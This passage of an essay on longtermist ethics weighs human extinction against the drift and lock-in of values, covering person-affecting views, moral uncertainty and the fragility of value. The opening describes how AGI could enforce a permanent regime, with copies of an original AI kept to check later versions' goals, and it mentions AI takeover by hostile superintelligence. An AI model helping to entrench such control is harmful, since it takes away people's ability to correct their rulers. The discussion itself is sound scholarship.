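4. Reload the original copy from time to time and use it to check whether later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the same goals.

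The last step would let the regime consult its founders directly, which no human institution can do. American judges, for example, have to work out what their founders meant. The method also doesn't require a single ruler, since two rival powers could use it to bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

Popular resistance might not threaten such a regime either. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects might then sincerely support the regime because somebody designed them to. This considerably weakens the option-value objection, which assumes that some people in a bad world would want something better.

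Space settlement could have a similar effect without any plan to control the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system could defend it against a far richer attacker. Targets are hard to hit across light-years, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wanted. If so, the first division of star systems might last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trade. A rule of first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Groups whose values had already drifted would keep whatever share they had then. Settlement might not be far off, because the Forethought essay estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

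A government could become permanent in stages. If it were secure for 10 years, it could use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of failure shrinks at each stage. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, the government would have only a 35 per cent chance of completing ten of them, about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk of failure started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 81 per cent. Past regimes have resembled the first case. MacAskill's reason for expecting the second is that better prediction, greater resilience to natural disasters and an eventual end to new inventions would remove many of the shocks that have brought rulers down.

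*Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at no less than the chance of extinction. MacAskill also estimates that uncertainty about the future's value, measured as its expected variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Both estimates are judgements, and they assume that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would bring explosive technological progress. History is better evidence that people would want lock-in than that they could achieve it, since rulers have often tried to entrench themselves or their creeds and have eventually failed.

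A drifted world that locks in its values will not correct them. In the worked example, if drifted worlds had even a 5 per cent chance of locking in, the chance of correction would be at most 95 per cent, and ending drift would still be worth slightly more than ending a 2 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who puts extinction first because drift is reversible must therefore think that drifted worlds are very unlikely to lock in their values, or that extinction is much more likely than 2 per cent.

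### Could a locked-in world come loose?

An AGI that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to keep learning about the world. What it learned could change its view of how to pursue its goals, and also the concepts in which those goals are stated. Suppose the constitution forbids harming persons. The AGI will meet beings its designers never imagined, and each decision about whether they are persons slightly shifts the meaning of the rule. After enough decisions, the regime may protect and permit quite different things even if the wording is the same.

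Reloading the original copy only partly protects against drift. The original can report what it would have said about familiar cases, but it also has to extend its concepts when it meets a new kind of being, and its answer may depend on the order in which it sees the examples. However, shifting concepts need not move towards better values. If a regime's idea of a person changes at random, the regime loses its original values without gaining good ones.

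A regime could also end by chance. Rational agents sometimes have reason to randomise, for instance to be unpredictable to an opponent, and over a very long period an unlikely choice might open a path the regime had meant to keep closed. If civilisation could last a billion years and the chance of escape is one in a million each year, the regime lasts a million years on average, a thousandth of the total. To last most of the billion years, it would need an annual chance of collapse of about one in a billion or less. Nobody has evidence about whether an institution could be that reliable.

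A reader responding to the LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argued that a single culture could dominate one star system but not many, because signals travel no faster than light and distant settlements could not stay in close enough contact to keep from diverging. This is a good objection to a uniform galactic culture, but it is weaker against the enforcement scheme, since each settlement could carry its own copy of the AGI and check it locally. And if star systems are easy to defend, settlements that drifted apart could each keep what they had, so some might recover good values while those with bad values remained out of reach.

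These possibilities make permanent lock-in less likely than its mechanisms first suggest, but they reduce the value of preventing it only if escape leads somewhere better. A regime that collapsed after a million years might leave a population designed to obey, with no memory of alternatives. In Tarsney's terms, a nullifying event would then have to change the population's values as well as remove its ruler.

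### How final is extinction?

The other half of the objection, that extinction cannot be undone, is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another civilization might take humanity's place. MacAskill puts the odds at better than even that another species from Earth would do so, and about even that aliens would.

Together, these odds leave only about a 25 per cent chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation on average, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than if no replacement were possible. In the worked example, ending drift would then be worth more than preventing extinction unless the chance of correction exceeded about 99 per cent, rather than 96. If a catastrophe killed all complex life on Earth, only aliens could replace human civilisation, and the threshold would be about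 98 per cent.

The possibility that another civilisation would replace humanity makes extinction less bad over billions of years, but the loss would still last an extremely long time by historical standards. A 50 per cent chance of replacement, spread over the 500 million years or so that the Earth may remain habitable, amounts to an annual chance of little more than one in a billion. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements would arrive no more than once in a million years, and he notes that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Even if replacement were eventually more likely than not, it would therefore probably take a long time.

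The replacements also matter because, if somebody else would probably fill the gap, the long-term case for preventing extinction depends on whether they would do better or worse than humanity. Someone who thinks aliens would do much better has no long-term reason to prevent extinction, while someone who thinks they would do much worse has a stronger one. Ranking extinction first therefore requires a judgement about the quality of different civilisations over immense periods, and a sceptic who believes such judgements are hopeless can't rely on one here.

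Survival may not be permanent either. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in a single century from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk is a constant r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a hundred million lives, since at least 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad objects that this treats the reduction as a cut in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century.

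If the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe only postpones the end. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, a civilisation that gets through this century can expect about four more. At 1 per cent, it can expect about 99. Thorstad applies this point to a 2017 cost estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. Using one of their models, they estimated that the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The table gives Thorstad's revised costs.

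| Total extinction risk per century | Programme works in every century | Programme works only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per year of life for the best health programmes in poor countries. He models only extinction and leaves open whether the same conclusions hold for other existential catastrophes.

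This is a problem for the case for reducing extinction risk, but it does not by itself change how extinction ranks against drift. MacAskill's reply that later risks cancel out of the comparison between S and F applies here too. If a civilisation dies out 400 years later, it gains little from having avoided either extinction or drift this century.

The cancellation is exact only if drift does its damage early. Slow drift counts for less, because at a risk of 20 per cent per century civilisation has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, and would probably end before erosion that takes that long became serious. But the worlds that efforts to prevent extinction save are likely to have high risks in later centuries too. In the earlier example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a risk of 2 per cent, or badly run, with a risk of 38 per cent. If these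 risks recur every century, the expected future beyond this century is 49 more centuries in the well-run world and 1.6 in the badly run one, an average of about 25. A saved world is 95 per cent likely to be the badly run one, so its expected future is only about four centuries. MacAskill likewise says that a world that needs saving is more likely to be "vulnerable in the long run".

The usual way to restore the value of preventing extinction is to assume what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. A civilisation saved now could then last for millions of years. Tarsney finds the idea plausible but speculative. Settling other star systems would protect civilisation against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered plagues or hostile AI. Hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined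 the dangers that worry people most today.

Someone who dismisses drift because its effects fade, but ranks extinction first because survival lasts, must therefore assume that civilisation will become secure enough to last for millions of years while its values and institutions keep changing enough to erase the effects of today's choices. These assumptions are compatible. Cities have outlived many governments and religions, and a species can last while its cultures come and go. But some of what might end the time of perils, such as close surveillance and AI that can predict and prevent threats, would also make it easier for whoever was in charge to stay in power.

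## Does unrealised potential count if its loss harms nobody?

Almost all the value in the calculations so far belongs to people who do not exist yet, and anyone with a person-affecting view will ask whom its loss would harm. If humanity dies out, those people never exist, so they miss nothing. If values erode instead, later people do exist, but a better world would have contained different people, so those in the worse world would not have been happier in the better one. On this objection, a flourishing shortfall wrongs nobody as long as the lives in it are worth living, so it has no place in a risk tally.

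### The non-identity problem

The point about different people comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a country must choose between two economic systems. The protective system requires firms to leave workers time for friendship, art and play, while under the open system competition gradually squeezes these out. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. After three centuries, the two possible populations have almost nobody in common. Suppose the average life is then worth 90 under the protective system and 60 under the open one, and any life above zero is worth living. A citizen of the open country cannot say the choice made her worse off, since she would not have existed under the protective system.

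Most people still think the protective system was the better choice. The non-identity problem is to explain why, given that the open system harmed nobody. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, distinguishes two responses. On a narrow view, the future citizens have no complaint, so the country ought to choose the open system if the protective one makes the present generation at all worse off. On a wide view, it matters that happier people would exist in place of less happy ones, even though they are different people.

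Value drift raises the problem more sharply than ordinary politics does. In Bostrom's scenario, minds copy and modify themselves, and under a locked-in regime the rulers might design their subjects. A worker designed to want only repetitive labour was never going to be a contented painter, so missing out on that life may not harm the worker.

Some drift counts even on a narrow view. People alive when it begins may live to see their culture decline, and they would have existed either way. Lives worse than nothing also count. In one of Thomas's examples, three future people have slightly bad lives, and the alternative is to have three different people with good lives at some cost to the present generation. He expects views of all kinds to favour the alternative, because people with bad lives have a complaint against whoever created them. A narrow view does not count drift towards a decent future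 that falls far below its potential, the partial erosion that MacAskill and others want to add to the tally.

### Extinction becomes smaller too

The objection applies to extinction as well. Thomas observes that extinction would kill about eight billion people, but that there might be 10^16 future people or vastly more if things go smoothly. On the total view, a one-in-a-million chance of that many extra lives could be worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. On a narrow view, only the eight billion deaths count, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which is still enormous but far smaller than the expected loss on the total view.

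Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, worked out what this implies for spending. He took a world population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of the risk. Each year of the project saves about 330,000 expected years of life.

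Dividing one figure by the other gives a cost of about $3,000 per year of life. Lewis reports a range from $1,500 to $26,000 and a mean of $9,200, probably because his inputs vary and cases with little benefit raise the average. Either way, the project looks expensive beside Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best health programmes in poor countries, though Lewis thinks it compares well with extra health spending in rich ones. If the risk were 16 per cent, Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes, and the project still removed a hundredth of it, the cost would fall to between $200 and $600. Lewis stresses that much of the remaining disagreement would then be about facts rather than population ethics.

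He also separates two kinds of narrow view. On presentism, only people who exist now matter, so a disaster in 2090 counts only for those of them who are still alive then. On the second view, everyone who will exist regardless of the choice matters, so someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms its victims. Slow drift matters very little to a presentist, because most of its effects come after everyone now alive has died. It matters only a little more on the second view, because by then the drift has probably changed who exists.

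### Three rankings of the same two disasters

The choice of view can reverse a ranking even if everybody agrees about the facts. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent a trillion later lives, while drift would spare everyone alive now but make each of those trillion lives a tenth less good. Suppose also that each death counts as the loss of one full life. This overstates the loss from the deaths, which is only about 3.5 billion full lives on Lewis's figures.

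The table shows the losses in billions of lives on the narrow view, on a wide view that gives no credit for creating extra people, and on the total view. The last two columns show the losses multiplied by their probabilities in the earlier example, where the risk of extinction is 2 per cent and half of the surviving worlds drift.

| View | Loss from extinction | Loss from drift | Expected loss, 2% risk of extinction | Expected loss, 49% risk of drift |
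|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wide | 8 | 100 | 0.16 | 49 |
| Total | 1,008 | 100 | 20 | 49 |

Measured against a good future, extinction would be a worse disaster than drift on the narrow and total views, but drift would be worse on the wide view. On the total view, drift that leaves lives worth living can never be as bad as extinction, but it can be the greater risk if it is more than about ten times as likely. On the wide view, drift that makes future lives only 0.8 per cent worse is as bad as the death of everyone alive. These calculations assume that value grows in proportion to the number of lives, which people who think value has a ceiling would deny.

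The wide ranking does not imply that people should prefer extinction to drift. If those were the only two options, drift would be better by 8 billion lives, since everyone alive would survive and the later people would have lives worth living. On the wide view, then, a good future beats drift by 100 billion lives and extinction by 8 billion, yet drift also beats extinction by 8 billion. No single scale can represent all three comparisons, because an outcome 100 billion lives below the top would have to be worse than one only 8 billion below it. A risk tally that uses the wide figures should therefore describe them as the gains from preventing each disaster, not as how bad each outcome is.

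The wide view also leaves out a large part of what MacAskill and Trammell call the shortfall. If drift removed a tenth of the future people and left the rest as happy as before, the loss would still be 100 billion lives on the total view, but nothing on the wide view, because the missing people never exist. Much of the loss is of this kind in Bostrom's example of eudaemonic agents who grow richer while their share of the world's wealth falls below 1 per cent. So is the loss in the society of unconscious modules, which has nobody in it to be badly off. If the future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, almost none of the shortfall counts on the wide view when the cause is that people use a tenth of the available resources, but nearly all of it does when the cause is that each life goes a tenth as well as it could.

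### Why creating happy people might not count

The wide ranking rests on the procreation asymmetry. In Thomas's version, we choose between creating nobody and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone else. We ought not to create them if they would certainly have bad lives, and we may create them, but do not have to, if they would certainly have good lives. The usual reason is that someone with a bad life can object to having it, whereas if we decide not to create a happy person, nobody exists to object.

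The procreation asymmetry alone does not explain why it is better to have happier people in place of less happy ones. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain both. He holds that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence, and he rejects the view that wellbeing is something to promote, with more of it always better. In a roughly similar way, people who make a promise have a reason to keep it, but they have no reason to make promises just to keep them. If there are going to be people in the year 2500, we have a reason to want them to live well, but this gives us no reason to ensure that there are any.

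Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's proposal more plausible than earlier accounts but have reservations about how much it explains. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a forum post by a philosopher who teaches Frick's paper, argues that Frick makes three conceptual errors, including using "state-regarding reasons" in two senses.

Christopher Meacham also reaches the wide ranking, but by using counterparts. When two possible futures contain different people, he pairs the members of the smaller population with members of the larger one and compares their welfare pair by pair. If the trillion people in the drifted future are different from the trillion in the good one, each drifted person has a happier counterpart, and the differences add up to the 100 billion lives in the table. Extinction leaves no later people to pair, so nothing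 is lost beyond the deaths.

Real decisions involve risk, which most of these theories ignore. Thomas sketches a rule for wide views that does handle it. To compare two options, add up the following:

- the difference in total welfare for the people who would exist under both;
- the difference in welfare for people who would exist under only one, up to the number that the two options have in common;
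- the welfare of any excess people in the larger population, but only if their lives would be bad.

Under uncertainty, the calculation uses expected numbers and expected totals. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent. The expected number of later people rises from 980 billion to 990 billion, but the additional 10 billion are excess people with good lives, so they don't count. The only gain is the 80 million expected deaths averted. If another programme lowers the risk of drift by one point, the number of later people stays the same and their expected welfare rises by the equivalent of a billion lives. Reducing the risk of drift by one point is therefore worth 12.5 times as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one point.

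Combined with MacAskill and Trammell's argument that rescued worlds are worse than average, this rule implies that the extinction programme could be wrong even if it were free. Suppose that lives in the worlds the programme saves would be half as good as elsewhere. If we share out the later people's welfare in proportion to their numbers, the average falls by about half a per cent. Over 980 billion people, that is a loss of about 5 billion lives, some sixty times the 80 million deaths averted. Someone could accept that the programme would then be wrong, but most people would more sensibly take this result as a reason to doubt the rule.

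Thomas also constructs a narrow, "soft" theory in the written paper, in which the happiness of extra people can justify a sacrifice but never require one. Suppose that cutting the risk of extinction by one point would impose a loss on the present generation equivalent to a billion lives. Subtracting the 80 million deaths averted leaves present people with a net loss of 920 million lives. The 10 billion expected later lives can cancel that loss but cannot outweigh it, so the sacrifice is permissible but not required. The same applies to sacrifices to prevent drift. This theory permits any option that maximises expected total welfare, so a person may rank drift beside extinction exactly as on the total view, but cannot tell others that they must.

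### Which views favour improving the future?

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, applied an argument of this kind to priorities in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a 2025 online discussion. He does not think that creating future people makes things better for their own sake, but if they are going to exist, he wants their lives to go well. Preventing extinction saves billions of people, but if humanity survives, its descendants could be astronomically more numerous, so he thinks it better to work on how their lives go.

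Another participant objected that nearly all our actions change who exists, so nobody can benefit those descendants either. St Jules accepted this for a strict narrow view but replied that the objection doesn't rule out two other kinds of person-affecting view. On wide views, it is better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one. On asymmetric views, it can be good to prevent bad lives even if preventing good ones is neutral. His argument is therefore strongest for futures with a great deal of suffering, and it depends on the wide view for futures that are merely disappointing.

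Aliens complicate the matter, because nothing we do today affects which aliens exist. If our descendants used resources that aliens would otherwise have used, those aliens could be worse off in the narrow sense. A strict narrow view could therefore give no weight to a drift that halved the happiness of a trillion human descendants, but considerable weight to the aliens' losses if humanity survived and took those resources.

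In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral on a person-affecting approach. The long-term case for preventing it therefore depends on controversial views about population. But they argue that, on most plausible views, improving future lives is good if a large and roughly fixed number of people will exist either way. Their example is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. A hostile system, or a dictator who controlled an obedient one, might well settle other star systems and create a huge workforce, in which case there would be many future beings whoever took control. Unlike work to prevent extinction, work on these dangers would still be worthwhile if the future were bad in expectation.

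The robustness claim covers drift towards Bostrom's population of conscious workers who no longer care about love or play, because there are as many of them as there would have been happier people. It does not cover his unconscious modules or a civilisation that stays small. It also fails on many narrow views, which make two futures with different people incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill call such views implausible for that reason. This is a fair report of most people's judgement, but it will not persuade someone who starts from the complaint that nobody was harmed.

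### Does the asymmetry make extinction desirable?

If bad lives count against the future and good lives count for nothing, it seems better for humanity to die out. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last generation deciding whether to have children. Among billions of descendants a few would surely be miserable, and on this view the happiness of the others could not make up for it. Thomas describes a theory with the same result, which tells us to choose the option that does the least total harm. Harm to a person is the largest amount by which they could have been better off under another option, and non-existence counts as zero. Suppose a child would almost certainly have a wonderful life, but would have a slightly bad one if a tossed coin landed on its edge. Having the child involves some expected harm and having no child involves none, so if the theory is extended in the obvious way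 to risk, it implies that nobody should ever have children.

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that Holtug's argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry already have to deny this. Suppose Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 is neutral, so the resulting pair (5, 1) is not worse than Afryea alone. The pair (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because its total welfare is higher and equally distributed. So (4, 4) is not worse than Afryea alone either, although she has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change is neutral. The economist and philosopher John Broome calls the neutrality of additional happy people "greedy", because combining it with something bad can give a result that is not bad overall.

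Neutrality can also cancel out gains. The pair (5, 5) is not better than Afryea alone at 5, since the only change is an extra person. But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), so (6, 1) cannot be better than Afryea alone at 5, even though Afryea has gained. Mogensen infers that other values in favour of human survival might be cancelled in the same way. The same reasoning seems to apply to the deaths themselves. Survival is better for everyone alive today, and it also brings a trillion new people. An imaginary outcome in which today's people die early but the trillion are much happier would be better than ordinary survival and, by neutrality, no better than extinction. Ordinary survival would then be no better than extinction either, and the 8 billion in the narrow and wide rows of the table would no longer count.

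Frick has since proposed resisting such arguments by holding that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what other options are available. Mogensen objects that outcomes may also come about without anybody choosing them. This objection is especially relevant to a risk tally, which lists asteroid strikes beside human decisions and is supposed to give the size of each risk regardless of what the reader could do about it.

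Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that every person-affecting view has problems. In one of his cases, narrow views must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts, and in another, wide views go wrong. He concludes that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century. If he is right about the total view's rivals, the missing billions count under drift as well as extinction, so both disasters are worse than their narrow figures suggest, and their order depends on how likely each one is.

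### Reasons against extinction that do not rest on potential

Some people reject the total view and still think extinction would be much worse than 8 billion deaths. Knutsson reports Meacham's point that thought experiments about extinction evoke feelings about preserving species, cultural diversity, traditions and knowledge, so they are weak evidence about whether creating happy people is good. These values may be real, though, and anyone who holds them has to ask whether drift would destroy them too.

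Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons against extinction:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- rational life and civilisation would disappear;
- people alive at the time would suffer pain or death;
- they would also suffer psychological traumas.

She argues from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person it affects. Only pain or death and the traumas count as reasons, because no particular person could make the others as complaints. So how wrong an extinction is depends on how it happens. Every victim of a war that kills everyone has a complaint, but if people jointly decide to have no more children, they might have no complaint apart from any distress the decision causes.

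Contractualism therefore gives less reason to include drift in the tally than to include extinction. Gradual erosion of values over three centuries kills nobody and may distress few people, since each generation grows up with the values of its own time. A takeover by force would be different, because its first victims could complain. Contractualists who care about tyranny would say the wrong was the takeover, and would count the mediocre but tolerable centuries that followed only to the extent that later people had complaints.

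Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the premise that merely possible people can have no claims on us. In a second article, about obligations to the past, they argue that earlier generations made sacrifices for the sake of those to come, and that the benefits of those sacrifices might never arrive if humanity died out. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that their case assumes without support that coming into existence can benefit a person. If coming into existence can benefit a person, the asymmetry is hard to defend even without their argument.

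*Ethics of existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Ord's five foundations for concern about existential risk as the future, the present, the past, the virtues of civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance. Concern for the present favours ranking extinction first, because drift kills nobody. Concern for the past, civilisation's virtues and cosmic significance supports that ranking less clearly. A society of tireless workers who have forgotten music and philosophy has abandoned much of what earlier generations worked for, and may have lost its virtues too. If humanity matters because it may be the only part of the universe that can understand the rest, a civilisation of unconscious modules hardly preserves that significance, whereas a conscious and curious one with dull leisure probably does.

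The value of culture and of the species cannot have unlimited weight. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, raises the worry that if extinction is the very worst outcome, survival must be better even when it makes things much worse for many existing or future people. Someone who ranked extinction last for the sake of culture or the species would have to prefer an indefinite tyranny over extinction, provided a little culture survived. Giving these values more weight also makes it harder to say that near-total erosion is about as bad as extinction, since some remnant of culture and the species nearly always survives erosion.

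### Ranking under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain of any of these views. One response is to multiply each view's losses by the probability that the view is correct and add up the results. Suppose that the narrow, wide and total views are equally likely and that a life is worth the same amount on each. Extinction then costs about 341 billion lives on average and drift about 67 billion. Drift is therefore the greater risk if it is more than about five times as likely as extinction, compared with ten times on the total view alone. In the example with a 2 per cent risk of extinction and a 49 per cent risk of drift, the expected losses are about 7 billion lives from extinction and 33 billion from drift. If extinction risk is 16 per cent and half the surviving worlds drift, the expected losses are about 55 billion from extinction and 28 billion from drift.

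The total view has an outsized influence on these sums because so many lives are at stake under it. Drift can be the worse disaster only if the probability of the total view is below about 9 per cent, however the rest is divided. The effect grows with the number of future people. Thomas calculates that with 10^20 future lives, someone who followed the total view would sacrifice ten times the wellbeing of everyone now alive to replace a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with the same chance of a good future. If even a tiny probability of the total view settles the matter, the person-affecting objection has little effect on anyone who decides this way.

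Another response is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability. Suppose the wide view has 60 per cent of the seats, the narrow view 30 and the total view 10. Adding up the losses puts extinction ahead, at 108 billion lives to 70 billion, but a majority of the members would call drift the worse disaster. Lewis uses the same device to defend work on extinction. If members with a person-affecting view think reducing the risk is a good use of money, though not the best, an uncertain person has more reason to fund it than if those members thought it worthless. Lewis's argument also strengthens the case against drift when members who doubt that creating people is good still care how future people live, but members who hold the narrow view add no support.

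Mogensen notes that some philosophers reject both methods because they think uncertainty about ethics has no bearing on what we ought to do. Anyone who agrees with them has to rank drift and extinction by whichever ethical view is in fact correct, and cannot use the average as a compromise.

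## Is a merely good future a loss on the scale of extinction?

If humanity avoided every disaster and built a happy, free and peaceful civilisation that lasted for millions of years, few people would call that a catastrophe, even if some other use of the same resources would have been a thousand times better. The objection is that beyond some point a future is good enough, and that ranking such a future beside extinction wrongly treats its distance from a theoretical maximum as a disaster. This objection doesn't depend on who would exist or whom the loss would harm.

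### A utopia and a gamble

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

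In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi offer a choice between this utopia for certain and a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction in the near future and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. They report a common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's forum name) use a milder gamble. It has a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future, and extinction comes only after a few hundred years, so it kills nobody alive today. Their intuitions still strongly favour the utopia, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

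Moorhouse and MacAskill also use such gambles to define how much a future is worth. On their scale, a future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. So anyone who prefers the utopia to the 0.1 per cent gamble values it at more than a thousandth of the best feasible future, and anyone who prefers it to the 10 per cent gamble values it at more than a tenth.

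The objection needs much more than that. If S is 80 per cent, non-survival is the larger problem only if F is above 80 per cent. Even if every surviving world became a common-sense utopia, someone who ranked extinction first would have to prefer the utopia to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future. Some people would, but the intuition in favour of the utopia is much weaker than at 0.1 per cent.

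These comparisons are about which prospect is better, not what anyone is permitted to do. Someone could think a gamble is better and still think it wrong to impose its risk on everyone else.

### What could a happy civilisation get wrong?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. They call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and fussy if very few are, say fewer than 1 per cent. The futures they consider are those that are likely if nobody tries harder than people do now to bring about the best outcome. The objector has an easygoing view, perhaps that abundance and personal freedom are nearly all that matters.

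Their first argument against easygoing views is historical. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and often the wrong was not obvious even to the victims. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who care little about animals can usually name another great wrong. For example, socialists point to worker alienation, and opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year.

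A common-sense utopia could contain errors that its citizens would never notice. It might be far too small. A flourishing galaxy could hold billions of times more value than one solar system, but expansion need not benefit anyone who already exists. Its citizens might own digital minds as people now own software, and those minds might work contentedly but live much worse lives than they could have had. If the citizens gave digital minds votes instead, the digital minds might soon outnumber humans and run everything. People who think human values are especially important would consider that a grave loss.

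People might also misunderstand wellbeing. If it consists only of pleasant experience, a culture of friendship, art and discovery wastes resources that could have supported beings in constant bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, a world full of blissful machines has lost almost everything of value. Money, education and health improve lives on nearly any theory, so the theories rarely conflict today, but a civilisation that can design minds would have to choose between them.

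Discounting future value is another source of error. People who discount each future year by 2 per cent will accept a plan that gains 100 units of value this year and loses 50 units in every year from 200 years onward, because the discounted losses total only about 44 units. Over a million years, the undiscounted loss is about 50 million units.

Someone confident that freedom and abundance are enough may reject the value each of these examples relies on, so the examples do not refute that view. They are a better argument against being so confident, since no arrangement is safe on every reasonable view. Past judgements about what is good enough are also a poor guide. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill recalls Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might think that today's rich countries have already reached it, but hardly anyone living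 in them thinks they are perfect.

### When the dimensions multiply

One flaw could do this much damage if a future's value is the product of its scores on several dimensions, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their average. A future that scores 60 per cent on each of five dimensions has an average of 60 per cent but a product of 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the shortfall would then be about 47 times as large a problem as non-survival, compared with about 3 times if the scores were averaged.

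In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each of N dimensions of a future gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. A future's expected value is 0.5 if value is the average of those scores, but 2^(−N) if it is their product. With five dimensions, the expected product is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, so F, the expected value as a share of the best feasible value, is about 5 per cent. Only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of 0.64, so the product view is fussy by their test.

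The model assumes that the five dimensions are independent. If all five always had the same score, because wiser societies do better on every dimension, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Moorhouse notes in the discussion of his forum summary that stronger correlation can raise the expected value of the future without improving the average score on any dimension.

The case for multiplying scores rests partly on an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have a life closer to an ordinary one than to an excellent one. This shows that one very low score can greatly reduce the value of the whole. But a rule that a future is only as good as its lowest score would explain the example equally well, and under that rule five scores of 60 per cent give 60 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 8 per cent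 because it compounds moderate failings, and the analogy provides no evidence that moderate failings compound.

Extreme fragility would also limit what anyone could achieve. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to MacAskill and finm, pointed out that if the future's value is the product of a great many dimensions, people will still get many of them wrong after any improvement. With a hundred dimensions each at 60 per cent, the future would be worth less than one part in 10^22 of the maximum, and perfecting ten of them would still leave it below one part in 10^19. The most valuable work might then be to prevent disasters in worlds where value isn't fragile and things would otherwise go very well. MacAskill accepted this for a hundred dimensions but not necessarily for five, and suggested that efforts to improve the future may matter most when there are fairly few dimensions.

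### Could value have a ceiling?

On the total view, a common-sense utopia is almost worthless compared with what is possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than the utopia. Many people find this absurd, and the natural way to avoid it is to put a ceiling on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the general form:

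V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

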